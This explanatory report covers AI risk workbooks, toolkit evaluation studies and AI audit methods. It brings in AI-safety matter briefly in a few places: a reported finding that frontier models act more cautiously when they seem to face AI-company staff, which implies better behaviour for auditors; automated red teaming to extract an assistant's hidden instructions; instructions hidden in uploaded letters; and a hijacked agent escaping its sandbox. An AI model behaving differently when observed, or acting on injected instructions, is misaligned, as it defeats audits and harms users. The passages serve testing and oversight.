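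### Filling in the UK government's workbook

The UK government's risk workbook, published on 8 September 2026, is much more specific than NIST's framework. The web version recommends a team with a mix of skills, ideally led by an "AI governance officer". The team works through a bank of questions under nine headings. One question under fairness is whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race, and one under redress is whether vulnerable people can use the complaints procedure.

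The team then scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood score of 1 means a probability below 5%, 2 means 5–20%, 3 means 20–50%, 4 means 50–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Next, the team compares the risk with the department's "risk appetite", which is how much risk of that type its board will accept, from "averse" to "eager". Finally, the team decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.

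Here are three hypothetical rows for the benefits assistant. They assume that 40,000 people a year ask whether they can claim a certain payment, that the assistant wrongly tells 200 of them that they can't, and that each of those 200 misses out on £900.

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Action | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant tells an eligible person that they cannot claim | 5 × 5 = 25 | Limit: the assistant never rules anyone out, and passes these cases to an adviser | Benefits policy lead |
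| People who write in Welsh get less accurate answers | 3 × 3 = 9 | Limit: put the same 300 questions in both languages before each release | Lead AI engineer |
| The model's supplier has an outage lasting 8–24 hours | 2 × 4 = 8 | Avoid: send users to the phone line automatically | Service manager |

The outage rating needs the least judgement, because the supplier has a record of past outages and 8–24 hours of downtime scores 4 in the toolkit's impact table. The Welsh rating is mostly a guess until somebody runs the test. An impact of 3 corresponds to a 2–4% rise in complaints, but people who receive a plausible wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

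The score of 25 comes from numbers, but it also depends on two choices that the web version's scales leave open. The first is whether to use the probability of a wrongful "no" in any one conversation, which is 0.5% and scores 1, or the probability that it happens to at least one person during the year, which is practically 100% and scores 5. The second is whether the cost to the citizen means each person's loss of £900, which is "negligible" (1) because it is under £1,000, or their combined loss of £180,000, which is "catastrophic" (5) because it is over £100,000. Depending on these choices, the same facts give a score of 1, 5 or 25.

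"Negligible" is also an odd word for a £900 loss for someone who lives on benefits. The toolkit does list impacts that are hard to quantify, including equity, fairness and public trust, and the team can consult experts and the people affected to choose a sensible score for these. That is reasonable, but the most important number on the row may then come from a discussion.

Multiplying the likelihood and impact scores can give very different risks the same result. A 4% chance of losing £2 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 scores 5 × 1 = 5, although the average losses are £80,000 and £4,500. The score also understates improvements. If advisers cut the number of wrongful refusals from 200 to 40, they prevent 80% of the harm. The total loss falls to £36,000, which has an impact score of 4, so the overall score falls only from 25 to 20. Counting the loss per person instead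 of the total would have lowered the score to 5 without helping anybody.

Someone must then decide whether a score of 20 is acceptable. The appetite levels are defined in words (a "cautious" department accepts "little chance" of a significant unfair impact), and the web version has no table matching scores to levels.

A team also needs to consider whether the suggested treatments suit its users. For hallucinations, the toolkit suggests only a policy that end users check the content for accuracy. This makes sense for a civil servant who uses AI to draft a memo, but a claimant asks the assistant because they don't know the rules, so they may not be able to check its answer. The toolkit lists better options for this case under poor accuracy, including human involvement in decisions, real-time alerts and adversarial tests by independent experts.

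One of the toolkit's questions is whether the people responsible have enough authority, staff and budget, and for the riskiest row the answer could well be no. A team can easily name the benefits policy lead as an owner, but the lead can't pass cases to advisers if none are free.

### Guidance for the model's supplier

The department would probably buy its model from a company, which has its own steps to follow. On its website, the Partnership on AI distinguishes three types of model (specialised, advanced and frontier) and four types of release (open, restricted, closed and research). Its practices cover the stages from early research to monitoring after release. "Baseline" practices are the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices go further. The company should go through the guidance again after a major update.

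The type of release determines what the company can still fix afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and change or withdraw it. After an open release, other people have copies, and the company cannot shut down what they build. For specialised open models, such as a music generator, the baseline therefore includes safety features that users cannot easily remove. Monitoring is only recommended, and can be as light as reading feedback on public forums.

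The Partnership's guidance covers some non-technical matters. For specialised open models, the baseline includes paying data labellers more than the local living wage. But the guidance leaves risks from a particular use to whoever builds the product, so the supplier's tests would not show the department whether the assistant understands benefits.

Parts of the guidance are also out of date. Its examples include GPT-4 and Bard. It also lists, as one sign of a frontier model, that the provider lets the model carry out commands or act in the real world. Many ordinary products now allow this, so a company that applied the test literally would have to treat them all as frontier models.

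### How each kind of aid is meant to work

Teams rarely follow these steps from a document alone. They use aids, each addressing a different reason a team might fail to deal with a risk.

A checklist reminds people of things they know but forget. "Have you tested the assistant in Welsh?" takes a few seconds to read and may lead a team to catch a problem before release. It won't help much if the team has no time to run the test, and a team can tick the box without running it. The open-ended questions in the UK workbook are harder to answer without thinking, but they take far longer.

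Model cards are for people outside the team. If the supplier writes in the card that it tested the model only in English, the department knows to test it in Welsh. Writing the card may also help the supplier notice the gap. Both benefits depend on the supplier filling in the section on limits, but Rao and colleagues found that few developers on Hugging Face had done so.

Some tools suggest possible harms while a team is still designing the product, when changes are easy to make. With *LITMUS*, a team describes the intended use, and the software picks out relevant risks and produces a card for each. This should help a team that lacks experience or has got used to thinking about its product in one way. But the team may mistake the suggestions for a complete list. A tool that draws on a general list may well suggest "unfair discrimination" but miss a more specific risk, such as one involving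 the Welsh language.

Test software lets a team measure how a system performs instead of relying on opinion. A programmer could use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, to put the 300 benefits questions to the assistant and get the share of wrong answers. Project Moonshot combines ready-made benchmarks with red teaming. PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, automates much of the red teaming. It can send the assistant an attack, grade the reply, then rephrase or disguise the attack and try again. The department might use it to test whether a user can get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. PyRIT would not detect that the assistant is using last year's rates, because that error occurs without an attack.

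A release gate is a point that a product cannot pass until it meets certain conditions. It is for teams that know about a problem but are under pressure to launch anyway. The OECD's *RAI Toolkit* (2026) entry describes an open-source example for generative AI and agents that combines risk scoping, evaluations, red teaming and human review in one process, with dated evidence for every decision. The OECD lists such tools without vetting them. A gate for the benefits assistant might require it to complete 300 test cases without wrongly refusing anyone, and require the policy lead to have read the Welsh results. The gate's value depends mainly on who can waive it, and if the manager with the launch deadline can do so, it is closer to a checklist.

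### Extra steps for agents

The department might later let the assistant fill in and submit claims. It would then be an agent, and a mistake could change someone's payments before any human had seen it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, include a companion report on managing such risks. It pairs ten hazards with ten principles:

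| Stage | Principle | What it could mean for the benefits agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Least privilege | It can open only the current claimant's file and cannot change bank details |
| | Traceable identity | Records show that the agent submitted the form, and for whom |
| | Auditability | A tamper-evident log holds every step |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | It handles 100 supervised claims before the public can use it |
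| | Adversarial resilience | Testers hide instructions in uploaded letters |
| | Multi-agent stability | Testers check whether its errors spread to the agent that calculates payments |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Software restricts it if its behaviour drifts |
| | Interruptibility | Staff can stop it and undo a submission |
| | Legibility | Staff can follow how it reached a decision |
| | Human oversight | An official approves any step that would end a payment |

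Least privilege is an old rule in computer security, and Casper and Mindermann describe it as one of the clearest areas of agreement. An administrator could set permissions once in older software, but an agent's permissions should change with its task. For example, the benefits agent might be able to read a claimant's rent records while it works on a housing claim and lose that access afterwards. Developers also run agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access, because a hijacked agent can use one to escape limits on the other.

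The agent's developer cannot do all this alone, because the department controls what the agent can access once it is running. Huawei Cloud warns its customers not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

Traceable identity means that the agent should use its own credentials rather than log in as the claimant, and carry proof that the claimant authorised it and for what. If it submits a false statement about someone's income, investigators can tell that the claimant did not type it. Auditability then lets them reconstruct why the agent did so, ideally including the plans it rejected. The principles can conflict, because a complete log of benefits claims would hold thousands of people's health and income details, and Google warns that logs become targets for attackers.

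Casper and Mindermann call these findings exploratory and say that the methods for multi-agent systems are especially immature. Most of the evidence is what companies and governments have written about their own practices and rules. The companion report treats agreement among them on a practice as a sign of convergence. Such agreement is good evidence that the practice is feasible and that engineers think it sensible, but much weaker evidence that it prevents harm.

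### What guidance concentrates on

To see which measures come up most, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 from 13 documents, including NIST's generative AI profile, a draft of the EU's code of practice and a Californian bill. They sorted 815 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories:

| Category | Mitigations | Most frequent subcategory |
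| --- | --- | --- |
| Operational process | 295 (36%) | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 (30%) | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 (21%) | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 (12%) | Model safety engineering (38) |

The 16 that did not fit included "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into a task for anyone in particular.

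Testing and auditing was the largest subcategory, and 12 of the 13 documents mentioned it. Model alignment, or technical methods for making a model follow human values and intentions, had only nine entries from five documents. Staged deployment and protections against conflicts of interest had eight entries each. Saeri and colleagues define a mitigation as an action that makes a risk less likely or less severe. On a strict reading, a test does neither until someone acts on the result. If a department's tests show that its assistant wrongly turns people away, the risk remains the same until the department makes a change.

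The counts reflect the choice of documents as much as the state of the field. NIST's profile supplied 203 of the mitigations and an earlier UK government paper supplied 170, together 45% of the total. The researchers chose documents that were already widely discussed, and most were about the developers of the most capable models. The documents offered less for a buyer like the benefits department, and even less for claimants.

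Some of the headings are also very broad. In its July 2025 account of the study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warned that an organisation could call almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk "risk management". In one survey of AI experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest rate for any practice in the survey.

Many recommendations don't come with a stated risk. Seven of the 13 documents explicitly linked their measures to risks, two only implied the link in their wording, and four made no link. A team that has identified a risk of wrongful refusals would have to work out which of several hundred measures might help.

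The MIT AI Risk Initiative's online database, *AI Risk Mitigations*, gives examples for each subcategory and links every measure to the document that proposed it, so the team can at least check what the authors meant.

Organisations do not always respond to incidents in the way the guidance recommends. Popchanovska and colleagues tried to fit responses to real incidents into the 23 subcategories and had to add nine more, some of them for organisations that denied the problem or defended themselves.

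None of these counts shows that a measure works. Saeri and colleagues did not evaluate effectiveness or cost, and they point out that how often a measure appears need not reflect its importance or how many organisations have adopted it. Thirteen documents might all recommend red teaming because it prevents harm, or because their authors had read each other's work. A count would be more informative alongside the state of the evidence for each measure. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of ways to protect young people, uses the same 23 subcategories and records whether researchers had only proposed each measure, had designed or built it, or had also evaluated it.

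## Do toolkits change how teams build AI systems?

Researchers know a fair amount about whether developers can use toolkits but very little about whether toolkits change what developers build. Suppose the team behind the benefits assistant works through a risk workbook and finds it clear. To learn whether the workbook changed the assistant, researchers would have to compare the released version with the one the team would have built without the workbook. Researchers who study developers almost never attempt this comparison.

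### How researchers have tested toolkits

Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications on 27 tools and counted the methods that evaluators had used. Some publications used more than one.

| Method | Publications |
| --- | --- |
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey after another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
| Think-aloud interviews, in which people describe their thoughts as they use the tool | 3 |
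| Survey on its own | 3 |
| The tool developers' own experience of using it | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work | 2 |
| Focus group | 2 |
| Other interviews | 2 |

Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of these described "initial effectiveness", one after trying a workshop guide in a classroom and the other after a series of pilot workshops.

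Evaluators often called their tests "realistic", but in many of them one person worked alone with a public dataset, such as records from the 1994 US census. In one test, the evaluators told each participant to act as the team's decision-maker. This simplified the test but meant that nobody had to persuade a manager to delay a launch.

In a typical small study, reported in *RAI Guidelines*, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues (2024) gave 22 guidelines to 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at a large technology company, then interviewed them. The guidelines suited people in different roles and encouraged them to reflect on ethical questions early in a project, but such reflection may not change the design.

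A good score for ease of use can be misleading. Berman and colleagues point out that the creators of many tools wanted to disrupt developers' habits, yet evaluators judged the tools partly by how smoothly they fit those habits. A form that takes two minutes will probably score well for convenience, perhaps because it requires little thought.

Kuehnert and colleagues found signs of validation for only about a third of the tools they reviewed, so many tools have not had even this much testing. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of the people who might use the tools. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, but only two were controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal why a developer abandoned a checklist, but not what the developer would have built without it.

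### Experiments with codes, prompts and risk reports

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) was an early test of the simplest kind of aid, a written code of ethics. In the experiment, 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios. Telling some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. The decisions were hypothetical, but the code seems unlikely to have much effect on developers facing a launch deadline.

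Farsight, a tool from 2024, had more success. Deng and colleagues note that its creators designed it with ten AI practitioners. It runs alongside the software where people write prompts for a language model, and shows news reports of related incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the product, who might be affected and how it could harm them. Farsight's users can edit or add to these suggestions.

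The creators tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, about half of them software engineers:

1. Each person spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from an email summariser, without help.
2. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three aids to use while listing harms from a program that detects toxic text. The aids were Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with the Shelby taxonomy of harms.
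3. Each person then listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

The third step matters most because it tests whether people learned something they could use without the tool. Each group had 14 people.

| Aid used in step 2 | Average change in the number of harms listed, from step 1 to step 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

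Many participants also changed their approach. Before using Farsight, most of them thought about technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterward, more of them started by considering who might use the product and for what.

This experiment measured the harms people could think of. Participants wrote their last list minutes after using the aid, so nobody knows whether the improvement lasted until their next project. It is also unclear whether the extra harms were worth a team's attention. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly. But the raters barely agreed with each other (κ was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so a real change in quality could easily have gone undetected.

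*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring decisions. The software it describes drafts a risk report for an AI model, using the model cards of similar models and records of past incidents. In a first study, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They saw both a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report.

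The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals. Each person chose between two models for a media company's task, such as writing subtitles. They then read about a relevant incident and the risks of both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with RiskRAG reports and once with ordinary model cards, using a different pair of models each time.

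Three of the researchers graded the participants' reasons. With RiskRAG, developers named more risks and more ways to reduce them, and justified their choices better. Designers also named more risks and gave better arguments, but the improvement among media professionals was not statistically significant. Some of the improvement may be copying, since a RiskRAG report gives the reader more risks and remedies to mention.

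The effect on the choices themselves was small. Of the 38 developers, 82% changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG reports and 76% after reading the model cards, a difference of two people. In both conditions, participants also read about an incident, such as software labelling a Black couple as "gorillas", and this may have changed more minds than either kind of report. Rao and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer, so a changed choice was not necessarily an improvement.

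The RiskRAG paper also suggests that the tool made people more cautious, because participants became less confident in their choices after reading its reports. But confidence also fell with ordinary model cards, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant.

The most recent of these tools looks for past incidents that could happen again in a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a digital wallet. The software matched it with an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A similar failure would be just as serious in a wallet that stores receipts.

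Tang and colleagues asked 21 graduate students and researchers to sketch a plan for assessing the risks of a product. The participants then used RiskLens, revised their plans if they wanted to, and rated both versions on 11 qualities, including clarity, completeness and rigour. All 11 ratings rose. One participant relied on "a gut feeling" at first but felt able to justify the ratings after reading about real incidents.

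The study had no control group, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not isolate the software's effect. Most people who spend up to two hours on a plan would probably prefer their second draft even without the software. The study measured participants' intentions and their opinions of their own plans. On average, they rated their willingness to use RiskLens at work at 3.86 out of 5.

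None of these four experiments measured a change to a real product. Farsight's results are still encouraging, because a team cannot address a risk that nobody has thought of. But the benefits team might list three more ways its assistant could mislead claimants and then launch it unchanged.

### What companies have adopted since 2023

Toolkits have become much more common in workplaces. In the pre-2022 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners had never used tools such as Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360, which measure whether a model treats groups differently. Some had never heard of such tools. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using them in daily work and adapting them to their own products.

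Earlier studies rarely found fairness checklists in everyday use, but in 2024 Madaio and colleagues found that data scientists and product managers were rewriting checklist items to suit their own workflows. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. In a 2023 study by Yildirim and colleagues, practitioners said Google's *People + AI Guidebook* had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked.

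Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, so some of the apparent change may reflect who agreed to an interview. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which avoids that problem. They felt that people around them had begun to treat AI ethics as more important. This is better evidence that attitudes changed, but it does not show whether their products improved.

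It is also hard to tell whether toolkits caused any improvements. Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation has led companies to write internal policies, hire specialists and set aside money. A company that does all this will probably adopt a toolkit as well. Its products might then become safer because a specialist now has the authority to question a launch, but observers might attribute the improvement to the toolkit.

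Most of the 161 studies did not focus on generative AI, and only nine included participants from Asia, so the findings may not apply to the newest systems or to teams in Asia. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace of work and the stakes may create different problems.

### How people misuse the tools

A toolkit can make a product look safer without improving it. One way is to run many fairness tests and report a favourable one. Suppose a bank uses AI to approve loans. It has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and half of each group would repay:

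| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants approved | 50 | 45 |
| Applicants who would repay | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, approved | 45 | 30 |

A test for "disparate impact" compares the overall approval rates. Here the women's rate is 90% of the men's (45 ÷ 50), which passes a common rule of thumb that it should be at least 80%. A test for "equal opportunity" compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The bank approves 90% of those men but only 60% of those women. A team that reported only the first result would hide a serious problem, even though the result is accurate.

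Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each meant or whether it suited their product, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Some of them may have been more confused than dishonest, since practitioners in several interview studies wanted to use fairness toolkits but did not understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity.

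Another common mistake is to delete the sensitive information. In a 2022 study, some participants tried to remove bias by dropping sex from the data. In the loan example, the model might still infer an applicant's sex from a career break or part-time work. Without a record of each applicant's sex, the bank would also find it harder to notice that it was rejecting women who would have repaid.

People also trust explanations too much. Interpretability tools produce charts showing which facts most influenced a model's answer. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use such charts without fully understanding them and then find reasons to accept the model's suspicious behaviour. Researchers have reported similar mistakes in several studies since 2023. In one evaluation that Berman and colleagues reviewed, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret a model's behaviour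 from the tool alone.

Finally, a team can treat completing a form as all it has to do. Practitioners told researchers they feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and many blamed a lack of time. The law can encourage this. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's finding that American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal procedures, which courts accepted as evidence of good faith even when the treatment of workers had not changed. If AI regulators mainly ask to see completed risk assessments, companies have a similar reason to concentrate on the paperwork.

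It is not clear how common any of these mistakes are. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and small studies, which can show that a problem exists but not how many teams have it.

### Weak tools or too little time?

Toolkits might fail to change products for two main reasons. The tools may be weak, for example because they are too vague, too hard to understand or wrong for the product. Or the tools may be adequate, but organisations don't give people the time or authority to act on what they find.

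Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 mention that companies give this work a low priority, and more than 100 describe tools and guidance as too abstract for real projects. At least 60 papers must therefore report both problems. More than 120 also report that practitioners lack the necessary expertise, which could be a failure of the tools, the training or the employer's hiring. These counts don't show whether the tools or the companies are the main obstacle.

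The review *Challenges of responsible AI in practice* (2024) also finds fault with both the guidelines and the organisations meant to use them. It starts from the premise that guidelines "currently fail to impact practice" and gives five reasons. Three mainly concern the guidelines, which are abstract, leave people to choose between conflicting values, and set goals that are hard to measure. The other two mainly concern organisations, where different people handle different stages of the work and too few have the job of arguing for responsible AI or answering for the result.

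In detailed accounts of their organisations, practitioners told researchers that product teams set the schedule, which left time for only a superficial check for bias. Companies assigned engineers to building the model before anyone could ask them to test it for fairness, and managers resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. The problem was worse at startups, where some people considered the checks important but the company was struggling to survive. A clearer checklist would not have given these practitioners more time.

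Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own employers, and those who did poor work have a reason to blame the schedule. But practitioners at many companies have made the same complaints over six years, so the complaints are probably not mostly excuses.

Toolkit designers may have made the problem worse by focusing on people with little power. Of the 82 tools for which Kuehnert and colleagues found some validation, 78% addressed the work of developers and only 18% addressed the work of organisational leaders. A developer can use a fairness toolkit to find the bank's problem with women applicants, but the person who decides whether to postpone the launch may never use it.

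The experiments provide better evidence that some aids are weak in themselves. Participants in a study have time set aside and no manager waiting for a release, so an unhelpful employer cannot explain a poor result. The code of ethics still had no observed effect, and the written guide in the Farsight experiment had no observed effect on the number of harms people could list afterwards. The guide's result comes from only 14 people, though, and it did lead some of them to think more about how people would use the product.

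Farsight and RiskRAG did change what people wrote, so the main doubt about tools like these is whether they would have the same effect in a workplace. Both explanations are therefore probably right, but for different tools. Giving staff a week to study a code of ethics might achieve very little, and a good tool for finding risks might be wasted if the company refuses to delay a launch.

### How to tell the explanations apart

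The clearest test would vary the toolkit and the working conditions separately. Suppose a large company has many teams building assistants like the one for benefits. It randomly chooses half of them to receive a toolkit. In a separate draw, it gives half of the teams three protected days and the power to delay the launch. Outside testers, who don't know what each team received, then count the serious flaws in the released products. The two explanations might predict these averages:

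| What the team receives | Flaws if the tools are weak | Flaws if the organisation is the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Toolkit only | 10 | 10 |
| Time and authority only | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 7 | 3 |

Only the last row differs. A study of teams working under ordinary conditions compares the first two rows, so it could show that a toolkit failed but not why it failed.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 30% of the teams given only time and authority fix a particular flaw, compared with 50% of the teams also given a toolkit. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 90 teams in each of these two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many comparable teams, and even fewer would let outsiders experiment on them.

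Berman and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from education and medicine for cases where random assignment is impractical. One is difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time. For example, a company might introduce a toolkit in its Leeds office six months before its Cardiff office. If serious flaws per release fall from 12 to 7 in Leeds and from 10 to 8 in Cardiff during those months, the estimated effect is:

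(7 − 12) − (8 − 10) = −3 flaws per release

This assumes the two offices would otherwise have improved by the same amount. The assumption would fail if Leeds went first because its manager already cared more about safety. Software toolkits also change quickly, so the version Cardiff receives may not be the one researchers tested in Leeds.

A cheaper approach would be to follow individual problems through a company's records. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to spend long periods inside development teams, where they could compare what people say with what happens. For each serious flaw in a released product, researchers could ask whether the team had used the toolkit, whether the toolkit had revealed the flaw, and whether anyone had asked for time to fix it. If the benefits team completed the workbook without noticing the wrongful refusals, the workbook needs improving, but if the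 team reported them and a manager launched the assistant anyway, a better workbook would probably have made no difference.

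## How is an AI audit carried out?

Auditors usually work through these steps, whether they are examining an AI system or the organisation behind it:

1. **Criteria:** agree what to check against, such as a law, a standard or the company's own policy.
2. **Scope:** decide which systems, risks and parts of the company to examine.
3. **Access:** settle what they may see and whom they may question.
4. **Evidence:** collect documents and records, and interview staff.
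5. **Testing:** run the system and look for failures.
6. **Findings:** report where the system or the company falls short of the criteria.
7. **Response:** let the company correct errors of fact and say what it will fix.
8. **Follow-up:** check the fixes, and check again when the system changes.

The choice of criteria can determine whether a system passes an audit. Suppose a recruitment company's policy is to test its software for bias before every release. If the company ran the test, found that the software marked women down and released it anyway, it would still pass an audit against that policy. The same software would fail an audit against a rule on how often it selects women.

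### An internal audit with SMACTR

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a detailed procedure for a company's own staff to audit a product before launch. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors judge the product against the company's declared ethical principles. The researchers, most of them at Google, borrowed much of the method from aerospace, medicine and finance.

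Each stage produces documents. The paper's simpler example is an invented company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles:

| Stage | What the auditors do | Documents | In the photo booth audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | Clarify the purpose and who could be affected | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment | The main harm is that the booth won't work for some customers |
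| Mapping | Find out who built what, and interview them | Stakeholder map; field study of the engineers' work; first list of possible failures | Some autistic people may smile differently |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's documents and look for gaps | Audit checklist; the team's model cards and datasheets | Only 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46 |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rate each risk | Adversarial test results; ethical risk analysis chart | The detector works worse for some groups |
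| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend what to do | Final risk analysis; remediation plan; design history file; summary report | Retrain on more varied faces, and leave the smile trigger off by default |

A datasheet describes what is in a dataset and how it was collected. The list of possible failures is called a "failure modes and effects analysis", a standard tool in safety engineering. The auditors start it during mapping, use it to choose their tests, and update it with the results. The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, holds the records of the whole project so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

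The second invented example is software that screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could leave a child injured or dead, and a false alarm could separate a family. Raji and colleagues accept that the reflection stage for this software might end with the company cancelling the project. That possibility makes the procedure more demanding than a checklist, at least in theory.

Like many of the measures Rismani and colleagues reviewed, the procedure does not define a passing result. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will ask how close the results for different groups must be to pass, and suggest that the field could develop thresholds, as safety engineers have done.

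Internal auditors can examine a system before launch and see records that outsiders rarely get, but they work for the same employer as the people they audit. The paper demonstrates the procedure only on invented projects, which have no launch deadlines.

### Governance, model and application

One team builds a language model, and many others build products on it, so auditors have to decide which of these to examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose three layers:

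- A **governance audit** examines the company that designs and distributes the model.
- A **model audit** examines the model itself, after its initial training but before release.
- An **application audit** examines a product that uses the model.

A hypothetical hiring example shows why all three matter. A recruitment company supplies software in which a language model scores CVs from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain uses the software to choose whom to interview.

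The governance auditors find that the supplier has a named person in charge of fairness, tests every version before release and investigates complaints, so the supplier passes. The model auditors then submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's first name and the other a woman's. The average scores differ by 0.1 points, so the model passes too.

But the supermarket has switched on a setting that discards any CV with a career gap of more than a year. Of 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women who apply, 10 men and 30 women have such a gap. The model scores the other 90 men and 70 women fairly, and the chain interviews the top half of each group:

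| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Left after the gap rule | 90 | 70 |
| Interviewed | 45 | 35 |

Women's chance of an interview is 78% of men's (35 ÷ 45), just below the 80% rule of thumb for disparate impact. The model auditors were right that the model treats identical CVs alike, but they couldn't have found this disparity because the discarded CVs never reach the model.

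A pass for the application is also weak evidence about the model. Suppose a hospital uses the same software without the gap rule and interviews men and women at equal rates, but all its applicants have British qualifications. If the model underrates Polish qualifications, the hospital's audit won't detect it, and the next customer may have hundreds of applicants with Polish qualifications.

A governance audit examines the supplier's procedures. If the supplier replaces the model next month, the other two audits will describe software that nobody uses any more, and only the procedures will show whether someone has to repeat the tests. Good procedures don't guarantee a good product, though, because the supplier may test every version only by swapping first names.

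Mökander and colleagues therefore want the results of each audit to feed into the others. The model auditors' report should state that they varied only the names, so that the application auditors know to look at career gaps. The proposal covers what to audit and when, but deliberately leaves out who should carry out the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results.

### What each kind of access allows auditors to conclude

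An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has "black-box" access. "White-box" access opens up the model's internals, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Auditors may also get the training data and the company's records. For the hiring model, the three might support conclusions like these:

| Access | What the auditors can do | A conclusion it could support | What they could still miss |
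| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Submit CVs and compare the scores | Changing the first name made no difference in these 1,000 pairs | A clue nobody thought to vary, such as a women's football club |
| Model internals | Look for signals inside the model that stand for sex, and use them to search for CVs with unfair scores | The model infers sex from hobbies and marks women down | Whether the company already knew |
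| Training data and internal records | Read the past hiring decisions the model learned from, and the company's own test results | The company ran four bias tests and reported the best one | A flaw that the company's tests also missed |

These kinds of access can't be ranked simply from least to most. An auditor with all of the model's weights might never learn about the three unreported tests, and one with all the records would still have to run the model to find a new flaw.

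Researchers broadly agree that auditors need at least to be able to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, works for any kind of model and is easy to repeat. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. The two positions are compatible. If 1,000 queries reveal unfair scores, the auditors have found a problem without needing further access, but when queries reveal nothing, they can't tell whether the model is fair or they asked the wrong questions. Looking at the model's internals or the records helps to narrow that down.

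One argument for auditing a system through queries has weakened since 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* maintains that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that in August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing whom the models seemed to be talking to. The average effects were small, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. A model may therefore behave better for an auditor than for a customer. The company could also give auditors a different version from the one it sells, by accident or on purpose.

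Query access itself varies widely. A frontier developer might let auditors switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and replies. The auditors can then tell whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack or would help if a filter didn't stop it. The difference matters if someone later finds a way around the filter.

Auditors can also be given more documents than they can use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that handing over a million documents has the same effect as handing over none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. For the hiring software, one conversation with the engineer who added the gap setting might save weeks of reading.

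Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access, since a leaked model is hard to get back. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise what the company can't share directly.

### From findings to follow-up

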